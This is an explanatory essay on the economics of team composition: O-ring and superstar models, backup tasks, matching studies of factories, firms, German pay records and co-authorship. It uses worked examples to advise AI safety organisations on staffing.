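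For a safety organisation choosing a director, the evidence from deaths is probably more relevant than the estimates for the largest companies. After a death, share prices fell by an average of 6.7% in the smallest third of Jenter and colleagues' companies, but rose by 1.6% in the largest third. They also fell at companies that had recently gone public. Safety organisations are mostly small and young, so the choice of director may matter a lot, even if the candidates look almost equal on a general ranking.

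### Large stakes without strong colleagues

Superstar models multiply a person's talent by the size of their audience or project, while the O-ring model multiplies it by the talent of their colleagues. When all projects are equally important, only the O-ring model gives a reason to put strong people together.

The table compares two ways of assigning four people, with skills of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, to two projects that need two people each. One puts the two strongest people together, on the larger project if the projects differ in size, and the other puts one of them on each project. In the first row, a project produces its full value times the average skill of its team. In the second, it produces its full value times the product of the two skills.

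| How skills combine | Projects worth 100 and 10: together | Projects worth 100 and 10: apart | Two projects worth 55: together | Two projects worth 55: apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged | 96 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| Multiplied | 84.6 | 59.4 | 64.4 | 59.4 |

When skills are averaged, the strong people should work together only because the larger project has two important seats. They don't make each other more productive, so if the projects are equal, the grouping makes no difference. When skills multiply, the strong people should work together whether or not the projects are equal.

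Gabaix and Landier find the same pattern when they extend their model to executives below the top job. They assume that executives' contributions add up without any executive making the others more productive, but the best managers still gather in the largest companies because every senior job there has more at stake. So when many excellent people work at one organisation, that is weak evidence that they raise each other's output, since each of them might have gone there because more was at stake.

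*Assortative Matching in Managerial Labor Markets* offers some evidence that executives' skills multiply, because a skilled colleague raises the pay of everyone on the executive team. But shared profits could also explain the higher pay, as with the investment banks' secretaries.

Kremer combined Rosen's multiplication of quality with Becker's matching. In earlier models of management, including one of Rosen's, more skilled managers supervised more employees. In Kremer's model, more skilled people get more skilled colleagues instead. Kremer also worked out an example in which the best people both supervise more employees and have better colleagues.

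### What happens when anyone can copy a safety method?

Published safety research fits Rosen's conditions fairly well. Suppose two researchers each publish a monitor, a program that checks an AI system's actions for signs of danger. One monitor catches 90% of dangerous actions and the other catches 92%, and they cost the same to run. If ten AI companies can copy either one, all ten will choose the better one. Its inventor gets all the users, and probably most of the credit, even though the two monitors differ by only two percentage points.

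But without that inventor, every company would still have caught 90%, so the inventor adds only two percentage points at each of ten companies. That could be extremely valuable if the remaining failures are disastrous, but it is much less than one might expect from the number of users. A researcher whose method has no close rival contributes far more, even if only half as many companies use it.

Copying a method also usually takes work, since a company may need engineers to adapt it to its own models. A method that stays secret can help only the company that owns it. If a company can run both monitors, the weaker one may catch some of what the better one misses. Lesser talent is then a better substitute, and the second researcher's work has value too.

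How widely research is used can change who should do operations. In the example of A, C and D, D should replace C in operations once a unit of research is worth more than two units of operations. Suppose ten companies now use the institute's research, making each unit worth ten times as much, while operations still serves only the institute. With C in operations, research contributes 170 and operations 8, for a total of 178. With D in operations, the total is 190 + 4 = 194, so C should go back to research.

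That reversal depends on the two functions adding value separately. If the quality of operations multiplies the value of the research, as in the O-ring model, a larger audience makes both more valuable. With operations skills of 0.8 for C and 0.4 for D, the institute produces 17 × 0.8 = 13.6 with C in operations and 19 × 0.4 = 7.6 with D. Multiplying both totals by ten doesn't change which is larger. The reversal also depends on A, C and D researching different problems. If they all work on the same one and everybody copies only the best answer, C may add little to A's research and be more useful in operations.

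### Do large rewards show talent?

Economists disagree about whether stars are more talented than their rivals. Rosen holds that they are, but in Adler's theory, first published in 1985, stars can emerge among equally talented artists (Adler, 2005, *Stardom and Talent*). People enjoy an artist more when they know the work well and can discuss it with others, so they choose artists who are already popular. A small lead that began as luck can then keep growing. Researchers also have reasons to read what their colleagues are discussing, so citations and invitations may exaggerate differences in ability in the same way.

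Pay can also mislead because it can rise without any change in talent. In Gabaix and Landier's model, if a tenth of companies decide to pay their chief executives twice as much as similar companies do, competition doubles the pay of all chief executives.

The history of executive pay only partly supports the assignment models. Between 1980 and 2003, executive pay at large US companies and the value of those companies both rose about sixfold. *CEO Pay and Firm Size* (Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat) found that the two continued to move together after that, falling between 2007 and 2009 and then recovering. But *Executive Compensation* (Edmans and Gabaix, 2016) points out that pay was roughly flat from the 1940s to the early 1970s while companies grew. It also cites a finding that 63% of new chief executives came from inside the company, which is hard to explain if companies compete for the best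 person anywhere. Competition for talent would also imply that company size affects pay less in industries where skills are harder to take elsewhere. *Does the Market for CEO Talent Explain Controversial CEO Pay Practices?* found very little evidence of this and concluded that size may be a proxy for something unrelated to talent.

Employers may also fail to find the best people because nobody can tell how good someone is until they have tried the job. Autor illustrates this with another model by Terviö. Actors' talent is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and an actor's first film reveals it to everyone. Studios keep anybody who scores above 50, because a newcomer would score 50 on average. If careers last 16 films, the average score of working actors is about 72. If studios kept only actors above 80 and tried more newcomers, the average would rise to 80. But a studio that discovers a star has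 to pay them as much as its rivals would, so it has little reason to pay for the search.

A safety organisation with a vacancy has a similar reason to prefer a known, fairly good researcher to someone untested. A funder who cares about the whole field benefits wherever a newly discovered researcher ends up working, and so has more reason than the organisation does to pay for fellowships and trial projects.

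## When do strong people achieve more apart?

In O-ring production, one person's failure wastes everyone else's work, but in some other work a colleague's success can make up for it. Kremer gives the example of an aeroplane with a second pilot who takes over if the first one fails. He notes that in this case it is best to pair the most skilled pilot with the least skilled.

Like the two software engineers' programming problem, flying the plane is then a backup task, meaning one that succeeds if any of the people doing it succeeds. With skills of *a* and *b*, the pilots' chance of success is

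1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) = *a* + *b* − *ab*

Here are the two ways of arranging the four people with skills of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6.

| Arrangement | First pair | Second pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong people clustered | 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99 | 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84 | 1.83 |
| Strong people spread across teams | 1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.96 | 1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.96 | 1.92 |

Spreading wins by 0.09, the same margin by which clustering won on O-ring tasks. How people pair up doesn't change the sum of their skills, so the difference comes only from the *ab* term, which is now subtracted.

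The gain of 0.09 cuts the expected number of failures from 0.17 to 0.08, even though it is small relative to 1.83. This could matter a lot if, for example, each pair is checking a safety test for mistakes before an AI company relies on the result. The chance that both pairs fail is 0.16% in either arrangement, because it is the product of all four people's failure rates. So a director who needs only one pair to succeed has no reason to prefer either arrangement.

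The calculation assumes that people make mistakes independently. If the weaker person in each pair instead misses everything the stronger one misses, the second person adds nothing. Clustering then produces 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 and spreading produces 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, a difference of 0.3 in favor of spreading. But if only the mixed pairs share blind spots, perhaps because each weaker reviewer learned the job from the stronger one, clustering produces 1.83 and spreading 1.8. A researcher's own student may therefore be a poor choice to check that researcher's work.

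### When only the best idea counts

Research teams often discuss several ideas and pursue one. If the team can tell which idea is best, the result depends only on its best contributor, which economists call a best-shot outcome. Suppose there are two teams, and two strong people have ideas worth 9 each while the weak people have ideas worth 6 each. Putting both strong people in one team wastes one of the good ideas, so the teams produce 9 + 6 = 15 in total. With one strong person in each team, they produce 9 + 9 = 18.

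The gain depends on the mixed teams choosing the right idea. If they choose at random, they average 7.5 each, and the total falls back to 15. The gain also disappears if both teams work on the same problem and can copy each other's answer, because everyone then uses the best of the four ideas, wherever it came from.

Teams can also combine their members' judgements instead of choosing between them. *Matching information* (Chade and Eeckhout, 2018) studies experts who each estimate an unknown quantity and then pool what they know. The paper measures expertise by precision, which is 1 divided by the average squared error. If the experts' errors are independent and the team weights their estimates correctly, the team's precision is the sum of its members' precisions.

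Ignoring anything the teams knew beforehand, a pair of strong forecasters with a precision of 4 each has an average squared error of 1/8. A pair of weaker ones with a precision of 1 each has an error of 1/2, so the total is 0.625. Two mixed pairs have an error of 1/5 each, for a total of 0.4. Mixing helps because extra precision is worth less to a team that already has a lot. Chade and Eeckhout found that the best experts should usually be in different teams even when experts' errors are correlated. If the errors are independent and experts can divide their time, each expert should divide it equally among the teams.

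These mixed pairs have to give the strong forecaster four times as much weight as the weak one. If they take a simple average, each pair has a squared error of 0.3125, which is worse than the strong forecaster's 0.25 alone, and the total is 0.625, the same as with clustering. A committee that gives its members an equal say may therefore gain nothing from spreading its experts out. Chade and Eeckhout also assume that colleagues share everything they know, but colleagues competing for promotion may not.

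### Larger teams and unequal projects

When teams have more than two members, pairing the best person with the worst leaves open who else should join them. *Sorting with Teams* (Boerma, Tsyvinski and Zimin, 2021) solves this problem for backup tasks, including cases where some projects are worth more than others.

A team's expected loss is the value of its project multiplied by the failure rate of every member. Moving people between teams changes each team's loss, but the product of all the losses stays the same, because it always includes the same project values and failure rates. When the product of several positive numbers is fixed, their sum is smallest if they are all equal. For example, 4 and 4 add up to 8, while 2 and 8 have the same product but add up to 10. The best arrangement therefore makes the teams' losses equal, where this is possible.

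Consider six people who fail 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 40% and 60% of the time, and two equally valuable projects that need three people each. A team fails only if all three members fail, and their failures are independent. If the three best people work together, their team fails 0.6% of the time and the other fails 9.6% of the time. If the best person instead works with the worst and one of the two who fail 40% of the time, both teams fail 2.4% of the time, which cuts the expected number of failures by more than half. Spreading talent evenly doesn't require a star in every team, since the team without the best person has three people of middling skill.

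Strong people can achieve more together when one project is worth much more than the other. Suppose the four people from the pilot example work on projects worth 100 and 10. Putting both strong people on the larger project leads to losses of 1 and 1.6, or 2.6 in total, while separating them leads to losses of 4 and 0.4, or 4.4 in total. With these skills, putting them together is better whenever the larger project is worth more than four times as much as the smaller one. So even if colleagues only back each other up, it can make sense to put two excellent people on the same task if a failure there would be much worse than a failure elsewhere.

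The losses can't always be made equal. Nothing is lost if a worthless project fails, so the weakest people should take the least valuable projects. Likewise, somebody who never fails gains nothing from good colleagues. In the full solution, the strongest people work with weak colleagues on valuable projects, and people of middling skill form teams with equal losses.

Boerma and colleagues also showed that their model can reproduce how much earnings vary within and between US firms. But they estimated workers' skills and the value of firms' projects from those same earnings, so the fit is weak evidence that colleagues are substitutes. Kremer's model, which assumes that colleagues are complements, can also explain a wide spread of earnings.

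### When one role needs more skill

Even when colleagues are complements, strong people can achieve more apart if some roles depend on skill more than others. Kremer suggests that an orchestra might depend more on its violinist's skill than on its cellist's. The second-best musician might then be most useful either as the cellist in the best orchestra or as the violinist in the second-best one.

Kremer and Maskin (1996), in *Wage Inequality and Segregation by Skill*, developed this idea with teams of one manager and one assistant. The team's output is

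*y* = (assistant's skill) × (manager's skill)²

Output is the product of the two people's skills, as in the O-ring model, except that the manager's skill is squared. A mixed team should therefore always make the stronger person the manager. With skills of 0.9 and 0.6, the team produces 0.6 × 0.9² = 0.486 if the stronger person manages and 0.9 × 0.6² = 0.324 if the weaker person does.

Two mixed teams produce 0.972 in total. If the strong people work together and the weak people work together, the teams produce 0.729 and 0.216, or 0.945 in total. Clustering produces less because one strong person becomes an assistant, a role in which skill matters less, and a weak person manages the other team.

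But clustering wins if the gap in skill is large enough. With weaker people at 0.5 instead of 0.6, clustering produces 0.854 and mixing 0.81. In general, mixing is better when

*L*³ + *H*³ < 2*LH*²

where *L* and *H* are the lower and higher skill levels. This is true when the weaker person has more than about 62% of the stronger person's skill. For backup tasks, by contrast, a larger gap makes mixing more valuable. It is therefore important to know why mixing works before deciding how weak a colleague a strong person should have.

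In Kremer and Maskin's model, people of middling skill can be either managers or assistants. Suppose four people have skills of 0.9, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.6. If the best person manages the worst and the two middle people work together, total output is about 0.91. It rises to about 0.95 if one middle person assists the best and the other manages the worst. Kremer and Maskin compare this to somebody with an MBA who can either start at the bottom of an investment bank or take a senior job at a less prestigious firm. A fairly good safety researcher may have a similar choice between a junior place in a leading team and running a weaker one.

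The model predicts that strong and weak workers will separate into different firms as differences in skill grow. Kremer and Maskin found some support for this. In France, the correlation between the wages of people in the same workplace rose from 0.36 to 0.44 between 1986 and 1992. US states with wider gaps in education also had workforces more divided by education. However, outsourcing cleaning and catering also leaves firms with more similar workers, even if the best way to form teams hasn't changed. The trends fit the model but don't directly test whether managers' skill matters more than assistants'.

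### When every team has to be good enough

So far, the aim has been to maximise total output, but an organisation may also need each team to meet a minimum standard. Suppose the outputs in the original O-ring example measure quality, and a client rejects any work below 0.5. Clustering produces one piece at 0.81 and another at 0.36, so the client rejects the second. Spreading produces two at 0.54, and the client accepts both. If the minimum were 0.7, only clustering would produce anything the client accepts.

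*No Line Left Behind* (Adhvaryu, Bassi and colleagues, 2023) describes a company that makes clothes for international brands and seems to spread its workers for this reason. The study covers six of the company's factories in Bengaluru, India, with data that include the daily output of 23,608 workers on 120 production lines between 2013 and 2016. Each line has its own manager and about 60 workers, and takes two or three weeks to complete a typical order.

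More than half of the workers moved between lines at some point, so Adhvaryu and colleagues could compare how much the same person produced under different managers, and how much different people produced under the same manager. They used these comparisons to estimate how productive each worker and manager was. Better managers tended to have worse workers, with a correlation of −0.16. In a simulation that gave the best workers to the best managers instead, output rose by 1% to 4%, depending on the factory.

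A survey of 80 production managers, who each oversee several lines, suggests why the company doesn't do this. About half said missing even one deadline could cost the firm a lot of money, and a third said the firm might lose the buyer. Nine in ten would move workers to stop a line from falling behind, and nearly all of those would send good workers to the slow line.

The orders support this explanation. Better workers were more likely to have worse managers in factories where production managers worried most about deadlines, and on orders from the largest buyers. The pattern also grew stronger in the days after one of those buyers placed an order. This timing is the most convincing evidence, because a permanent difference between factories couldn't explain it. The survey is less convincing on its own because it took place more than two years after the production data ended.

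The estimated gain of 1–4% is less certain, because nobody reorganised the factories to test it. The statistical model adds the logarithms of the worker's and manager's contributions, which is the same as multiplying the contributions, so it builds in some of the complementarity that makes clustering look productive. Managers also stayed on the same lines, so the study can't fully separate the effect of a good manager from the effect of a good line. Because the study matches workers with managers, it gives little evidence about whether two excellent workers should sit next to each other. Each worker had a machine and a stock of material, which limited how much they affected their neighbours.

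Adhvaryu and colleagues mention similar patterns in the public sector. Better managers in Italy's social security agency tended to run weaker offices, and high-performing World Bank officials were more likely to work in countries where the bank's work was going badly. Public bodies may also have to provide an acceptable service everywhere, even when concentrating their best people would produce more in total. A safety organisation could face the same constraint if each of its projects has a different funder who expects decent results.

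### When clustering makes pay more expensive

Clustering can also raise an employer's wage bill by more than it raises output. *The Optimal Assortativity of Teams Inside the Firm* (Kambhampati and Segura-Rodriguez, 2021) shows how this can happen when a manager can't observe people's skill or effort. The manager has to ask people how skilled they are, form teams of two and pay bonuses for success, and pay can't fall below zero.

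An example based on the simpler 2020 version of the model shows the problem. A successful project is worth 1, and each person would give up 0.1 to avoid working hard. The project fails unless both members of the team work hard. If they do, two strong people succeed 81% of the time, a mixed pair 60% and two weak people 40%. Clustering is slightly more productive, because two clustered teams have an expected output of 1.21 and two mixed teams 1.20.

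Someone in a weak pair needs a bonus of 0.25 to make hard work worthwhile, because they have a 40% chance of getting it. A strong person who pretended to be weak and joined a weak partner would have a 60% chance of the same bonus, making it worth 0.15 on average. That is 0.05 more than the cost of the effort. The manager must offer strong people at least that much extra to persuade them to be honest.

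In a mixed pair, the weak person needs a bonus of only 0.167, because they have a 60% chance of success. A strong person who pretended to be weak would get a strong partner and an 81% chance of that bonus, so they would gain about 0.035 on average after the cost of their effort. Mixing therefore saves at least 0.03 in pay for the two strong people together, three times the output it loses. Clustering also gives weak people a reason to pretend to be strong, since they would get better partners, so the manager has to pay them extra to prevent this too.

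Kambhampati and Segura-Rodriguez find that this problem is most serious when strong people are rare, when weak teams do much worse than strong ones, and when colleagues complement each other only slightly. If the manager can observe either skill or effort, clustering is still best. The problem therefore matters less to an organisation that knows its staff well. It also matters less to a funder who cares about total output and doesn't mind if some of the money goes to staff as extra pay. A nonprofit with a fixed budget would mind, because it could have used that money to hire somebody else.

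In 2020, Kambhampati and Segura-Rodriguez suggested that incentives like these could explain the pattern in the Indian factories without any pressure from buyers. The deadline explanation seems more likely. The factories recorded each worker's daily output, so managers already knew fairly well who was productive. The incentive theory also doesn't explain why the pattern grew stronger when a large order arrived. But it does show why an employer might mix strong and weak people even if clustering would produce more.

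### Should people choose their own teams?

If an organisation's best arrangement is to spread people out, they may prefer a different one. Cowgill, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Stable Matching on the Job?*, studied this in a large organisation where workers and managers ranked each other before moving to new roles. The organisation matched them using deferred acceptance. In one version, each worker applies to their favourite manager, who provisionally keeps the applicant they prefer and rejects the others. Rejected workers apply to their next choice, and managers can replace the applicant they kept with a new one they prefer. This continues until no rejected worker has a manager left to apply to.

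Cowgill and colleagues compared these matches with the ones that would be best by the organisation's own measure of quality.

| | Matches the firm would choose | Matches based on preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Value compared with random matches in the same job category | 33% higher | 5% higher |
| Who works with whom | Strong with weak | Strong with strong |
| Use of skills | Draws on existing expertise | Helps workers learn new skills |

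People ranked the preference-based matches about 38 percentiles higher on average. An earlier draft, *Preferences and Productivity in Job Matching* (2022), explains why the firm would separate its best people. Projects under the best managers were likely to succeed anyway, so a star worker would add more elsewhere. But the best workers and managers ranked each other highly, so following their preferences put them together.

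Much of the 33% gain probably comes from matching people with work that suits them rather than from spreading out strong people, since the draft found that workers were quite specialised and that the firm's best matches had only a slight tendency to pair strong with weak. The percentages also compare the estimated value of different assignments, and the organisation's measure might miss things that workers know about themselves. If people quit or stop trying because they dislike their new role, the firm's preferred matches will be worth less than estimated. Because the study covers one organisation, it can show that preferences and productivity sometimes conflict, but not how often.

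Letting people choose their teammates can also cause problems when teams pool information. *Why Informationally Diverse Teams Need Not Form, Even When Efficient* (Kambhampati, Segura-Rodriguez and Shao, 2022) models research organisations whose staff form their own teams. The best arrangement has as many teams as possible whose members know different things. But a few people may form a diverse team that suits them and leave everyone else in teams whose members all know much the same things. The people in the first team have no reason to consider what they could have added to other teams.

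One compromise is to let people choose within limits. The American Association for Physician Leadership's summary of research by Cowgill and colleagues suggests capping how many top performers one manager can hire, or how many can apply to the same team. It also suggests giving workers more choice when staff are hard to keep, and managers more say when efficiency matters most. For a young safety organisation, the skills people learn may be another reason to give them some choice. A match that is only 5% better than random this year could be worth more in the long run if the person learns to lead their own team.

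## Can comparative advantage and O-ring production both hold?

Both can hold because they are mostly about different questions. Comparative advantage is about which function each person should take, and O-ring production is about who should share a team. A director with one team only needs to fill its roles, but it still matters whether the team members' contributions add or multiply.

When we added the outputs together, the institute did slightly better with C in operations than with D. We can instead treat each score as a mark out of ten for how well the person would do the job, and multiply the three marks.

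| Who takes operations | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| A | 19 | 9 × 7 × 3 = 189 |
| C | 25 | 10 × 7 × 8 = 560 |
| D | 23 | 10 × 9 × 4 = 360 |

A perfect team would score 1,000, so the institute's work keeps 56% of its full value with C in operations and 36% with D there. The advantage of putting C rather than D in operations has grown from 9% to 56%. C is only 29% better than D at research but twice as good at operations. Within one team, O-ring production therefore strengthens the case for putting a strong person in operations.

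With two teams, the director also has to decide who works with whom. Suppose the institute again hires a second A, a second C and a second D. Both Cs still belong in operations. If each team has one A and one D doing research, the teams produce 560 each, or 1,120 in total. If both As are in one team and both Ds in the other, the teams produce 800 and 392, or 1,192 in total. The best arrangement is consistent with both theories, because it assigns the Cs to operations by comparative advantage and groups the researchers as O-ring production predicts.

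In this example, which function people work in matters much more than how the researchers are grouped. Grouping the researchers well adds 72 to output. Putting the Ds in operations instead of the Cs would cut the output of the two mixed teams by 400, from 1,120 to 720.

### When multiplying changes the answer

Adding people's scores can put a different person in a given seat than multiplying them. Suppose a smaller institute has one research seat and one operations seat. This time A scores 10 in research and 5 in operations, while a weaker colleague, B, scores 4 and 1.

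| Arrangement | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| A in research, B in operations | 10 + 1 = 11 | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| A in operations, B in research | 5 + 4 = 9 | 5 × 4 = 20 |

If outputs add, A should do research, because A would lose 5 points by moving to operations and B would lose only 3. If outputs multiply, A should do operations, because B would do it so badly that nine tenths of A's research would be wasted.

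By the textbook definition, A has the comparative advantage in operations, giving up 2 units of research for each unit of operations while B gives up 4. This ratio can mislead when outputs add and each person fills one whole seat. When outputs multiply, it is always right. To see why, multiply the research scores of A, C and D from the first example, which gives 10 × 9 × 7 = 630. Moving someone to operations replaces their research score with their operations score, so it multiplies the 630 by the ratio between the two:

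- A: 630 × 3/10 = 189
- C: 630 × 8/9 = 560
- D: 630 × 4/7 = 360

The best choice for operations is whoever has the highest ratio of operations to research, and so gives up the least research per unit of operations. In the 80,000 Hours example of Carlie and Dave, Carlie had the textbook comparative advantage in research but did more good in outreach when outputs were added. If research and outreach multiplied, the same reasoning would put her in research, for a total of 2 × 4 = 8 instead of 7 × 1 = 7.

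When outputs multiply, the director no longer has to decide how much a unit of operations is worth compared with a unit of research. Halving every operations score halves every total, so C still wins, by 280 to 180.

The director still has to judge whether the quality of the work multiplies the value of everyone else's. Losing access to computing power stops everyone's experiments, while a late expenses payment annoys one person. Most operations work is probably somewhere between the two.

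Also, the stronger person doesn't always belong in operations when scores are multiplied. If B scored 3 in operations instead of 1, A should stay in research, because the total would be 30, compared with 20 if A moved to operations. Kremer also considered firms in which some tasks are so simple that skill makes no difference. People below a certain skill level do those tasks, and everyone above it does the work where quality multiplies.

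### How specialisation makes colleagues complements

So far, colleagues have been complements because the examples assumed that their outputs multiply. In *Superstar Teams*, Freund instead derives complementarity from comparative advantage.

Each worker in the model has a separate skill for each of a very large number of tasks. Freund calls the average of a worker's skills their "talent" and how much those skills vary between tasks "skill specificity". Teams have two people, and the firm gives each task to the person whose time is worth less relative to their skill at it. If one engineer's hour is worth twice as much as her colleague's, she should take only the tasks at which she is more than twice as good.

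When the firm divides the tasks in the best way, two people with talents *x*₁ and *x*₂ produce

*y* = (*x*₁ʳ + *x*₂ʳ)¹ᐟʳ, where *r* = 1/(1 + *s*)

Here *s* is skill specificity multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that measures how different the two people's strengths are. If *s* is 0, the formula adds the two talents. If *s* is 1, it adds their square roots and squares the result. The table applies the formula to two people with a talent of 9 and two with a talent of 4.

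| Value of *s* | Strong together, weak together | Two mixed pairs | Gain from clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 + 8 = 26 | 13 + 13 = 26 | None |
| 1 | 36 + 16 = 52 | 25 + 25 = 50 | 4% |
| 3 | 144 + 64 = 208 | 98 + 98 = 196 | 6% |

In the first row, people are either equally good at every task or good at exactly the same ones. They gain nothing by dividing the work, and it makes no difference who works with whom. As skills become more specific, dividing the work produces more, but a weak colleague also does more damage. A strong person in a mixed pair does 69% of the tasks when *s* is 0 and only 60% when *s* is 1. Each extra task takes her further from what she does best, so the weaker person does more of the work.

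The formula also implies that the best teams combine similar overall talent with different strengths. Two people who each have a talent of 9 produce 36 if their strengths are unrelated and skills are specific enough for *s* to reach 1. If they are good at the same tasks, *s* falls to 0 and they produce 18.

In Kremer's model, every task must succeed. In Freund's model, more of one task can partly make up for less of another, but colleagues are still complements. An excellent researcher and an excellent head of operations can fit Freund's model better than two excellent researchers with the same strengths.

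A study of estate agents points the same way. *Heterogeneous complementarity and team design* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that pairing two agents who did best alone did not produce the highest team output. It concluded that firms could get more output from the same staff by working out which kinds of agent work well together, which basic performance figures don't show.

### What German pay records show

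Freund tested the model on records of everyone employed at a 1.5% sample of German workplaces. The main analysis uses 3.6 million yearly observations of full-time workers in western Germany between 2010 and 2017. To measure talent, Freund sorted workers into ten equal groups by long-run earnings, after adjusting for things like age and employer.

Better colleagues raised pay more for more talented workers. When colleagues improved by one group, pay rose more for someone in the top group than for someone in the fifth group, and the difference was about 3% of the average wage.

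Nobody has data on how good each person is at each task, so Freund inferred skill specificity from this pattern. Freund calibrated the model by choosing the level of specificity at which simulated workers showed the same difference in pay, and chose four other values at the same time to match average pay, the spread of pay, income while unemployed and how quickly unemployed people find work.

None of these targets involved who works with whom, so clustering is a fair test of the model. The calibrated model produces a correlation of 0.45 between the talent of colleagues, compared with 0.64 in the data. Specialisation could therefore explain much of the clustering in German workplaces, but probably not all of it. Freund notes that people may also enjoy working with others like themselves, and that better firms may attract more talented people.

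The model also fits Jäger and Heining's finding that a specialised worker's death lowers the pay of colleagues in other occupations, though less closely. Pay eventually fell by about 2%, less than the model predicts.

The supplement to Freund's paper gives results by industry. In scientific research and development, as in health care, better colleagues raised the pay of talented workers less than that of weaker ones. The theory predicts the opposite, because the work in both industries is fairly complex. The research sample is one of the smallest, with about 24,000 observations, and rigid pay scales might hide what people contribute. Computer programming, which is also close to much AI safety work, fits the theory. Even so, the German average may be a poor guide to staffing a research lab.

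### How much depends on finding the right colleagues?

In Freund's calibrated model, if two pairs each combine someone from the top of the talent range with someone from the bottom, putting the two top people together and the two bottom people together would raise the four people's total output by 23%. Few real pairs are so uneven. Perfect matching across the whole economy, pairing equally talented colleagues whose strengths are unrelated, would raise output by 6%.

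Giving everyone a colleague as talented as their current one, but with unrelated strengths, would raise output by 4.2%, which is most of that 6%. Further clustering by talent would add less because German workplaces are already fairly clustered. An organisation whose staff already meet a similar standard may be in the same position, and should pay more attention to what its next recruit can do that its current staff can't.

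Freund also simulated what happens when skills become more specific, and estimated that less than half of the potential productivity gain may be realised unless matching improves too. In the detailed results, the share is roughly half with Germany's existing matching, and about a third if people pair up regardless of talent and their strengths overlap more. The 2025 version of the paper again concludes that specialisation brings smaller gains when people struggle to find colleagues with complementary expertise.

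Freund presents these figures as illustrations of the theory, not precise estimates, and they depend on a model with teams of two in which workers receive half the value a match creates. The direction of the result is more believable than its size. If an AI safety organisation takes months to fill a post, it may get less from hiring a very narrow specialist than the person's record suggests, because finding the colleague who makes that specialist useful may take just as long.

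### Cellist in the best orchestra or violinist in the second best?

All tasks are equally important in Freund's model, so no role depends more on skill than another, whereas in Kremer's orchestra the violinist's skill matters more than the cellist's. If musicians choose an instrument before anyone knows how good they will be, their roles are already fixed, so the O-ring argument applies as before and the best violinist joins the best cellist.

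If people can still choose their roles, nobody can settle who does what before settling who works together. Suppose four musicians differ in skill, but each plays the violin and the cello equally well. The second-best should play the cello alongside the best musician but the violin alongside anyone else, so her comparative advantage depends on whom she plays with.

Kremer and Maskin's formula for managers and assistants can show which orchestra she should join. Suppose an orchestra's quality is the cellist's skill times the square of the violinist's, and the four musicians have skills of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Total quality is highest when the best musician plays the violin in one orchestra with the third-best on the cello, and the second-best plays the violin in the other with the weakest on the cello.

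If the second-best and third-best musicians swap places, the best orchestra gets a better cellist and gains 0.9² × (0.8 − 0.7) = 0.081. The second-best orchestra gets a worse violinist and loses 0.6 × (0.8² − 0.7²) = 0.09. The loss is larger, so the second-best musician should remain a violinist in the second-best orchestra.

If the weakest musician had a skill of only 0.3, the swap would cost the second orchestra just 0.045. The second-best musician should then become the cellist in the best orchestra, because her violin playing is worth little with such a weak partner. In general, she should join the best orchestra if

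(best)² > weakest × (second-best + third-best)

With this formula, the answer depends on how skill is distributed. A brilliant violinist in the best orchestra draws her to it, and a competent cellist in the second-best keeps her there. When all four are close in skill, she should lead the second orchestra.

It also matters how much each role depends on skill. Kremer and Maskin note that a change in technology can also separate strong and weak workers. If new music made the cello part as demanding as the violin part, so that an orchestra's quality was just the product of its two players' skills, the same swap would raise the best orchestra's quality by 0.09 and lower the other's by only 0.06. The second-best musician should then always play with the best.

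## What do papers and patents show about strong and weak co-authors?

The best arrangement of the four musicians depended on an assumed formula. Research provides enough data to estimate such a formula, because the same person often writes some papers alone and others with stronger or weaker co-authors.

Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019), in *Decoding Team and Individual Impact in Science and Invention*, used this variation in 24 million papers and 3.9 million US patents. They gave each person an index of how many citations their solo work could expect, and estimated how the indices of co-authors combine. For two people with indices *a* and *b*, the joint work's expected citations are

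*y* = β × ((*a*^ρ + *b*^ρ)/2)^(1/ρ)

β is the advantage of working in a pair. If it is 2, two equally good authors get twice as many citations for a joint paper as either would for a solo one. The rest of the formula is a generalised mean, an average that can lean towards the higher or the lower number depending on the exponent ρ. When ρ is 1, it is the ordinary average. Higher values give more weight to the stronger author, and lower values give more weight to the weaker one. The authors are complements whenever ρ is below 1.

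Suppose two people have an index of 20 and two have an index of 5, and β is 2.05. If ρ is −1, a mixed pair's average is 2 ÷ (1/20 + 1/5) = 8, so its paper gets 8 × 2.05 = 16.4 citations. The table shows the results for other values of ρ.

| ρ | What decides the result | One mixed pair | Two mixed pairs | Two matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | The stronger author | 41 | 82 | 51.25 |
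| 1 | Both equally | 25.6 | 51.25 | 51.25 |
| Close to 0 | The square root of the product | 20.5 | 41 | 51.25 |
| −1 | Mostly the weaker author | 16.4 | 32.8 | 51.25 |
| Very low (negative) | The weaker author | 10.25 | 20.5 | 51.25 |

The last column never changes, because the average of two equal numbers is the same whichever way it leans.

Ahmadpoor and Jones found that ρ was below 1 in every field. The median was −1.49 for papers and −0.95 for patents, so the weaker author usually mattered more. The median advantage of pairs was 2.05 for papers and 1.44 for patents.

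With ρ at −1, the stronger author in the example gets 16.4 citations for the joint paper but would have got 20 alone. The joint paper does as well as her solo work only if her co-author's index is at least about a third of hers, or about half for patents, where pairs have a smaller advantage. Whether she should work alone also depends on how much time the co-author saves her, which citation counts don't measure.

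Clustering helps here even without increasing returns, as in Freund's model. Freund's formula has the same shape, but its exponent is always between 0 and 1, so it can't produce complementarity as strong as Ahmadpoor and Jones's medians imply.

### How far below 1 is ρ?

Most researchers write only a few papers, so estimates of their ability are noisy, and the noise can distort the estimate of ρ. *A Neyman-Orthogonalization Approach to the Incidental Parameter Problem in Likelihood Models* (Bonhomme, Jochmans and Weidner, 2024) develops a correction and applies it to articles by economists. It first estimates each author's ability from solo articles, then builds equations for ρ in which small errors in those estimates largely cancel out.

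The uncorrected estimate of ρ was 0.13. In the 2026 version of the paper, the corrected estimate was about 0.41 (standard error 0.18), and the advantage of pairs was about 1.28. With these values, the two mixed pairs in the example would produce 28.2 and the matched pairs 32, so clustering would add 13%, compared with 56% when ρ is −1.

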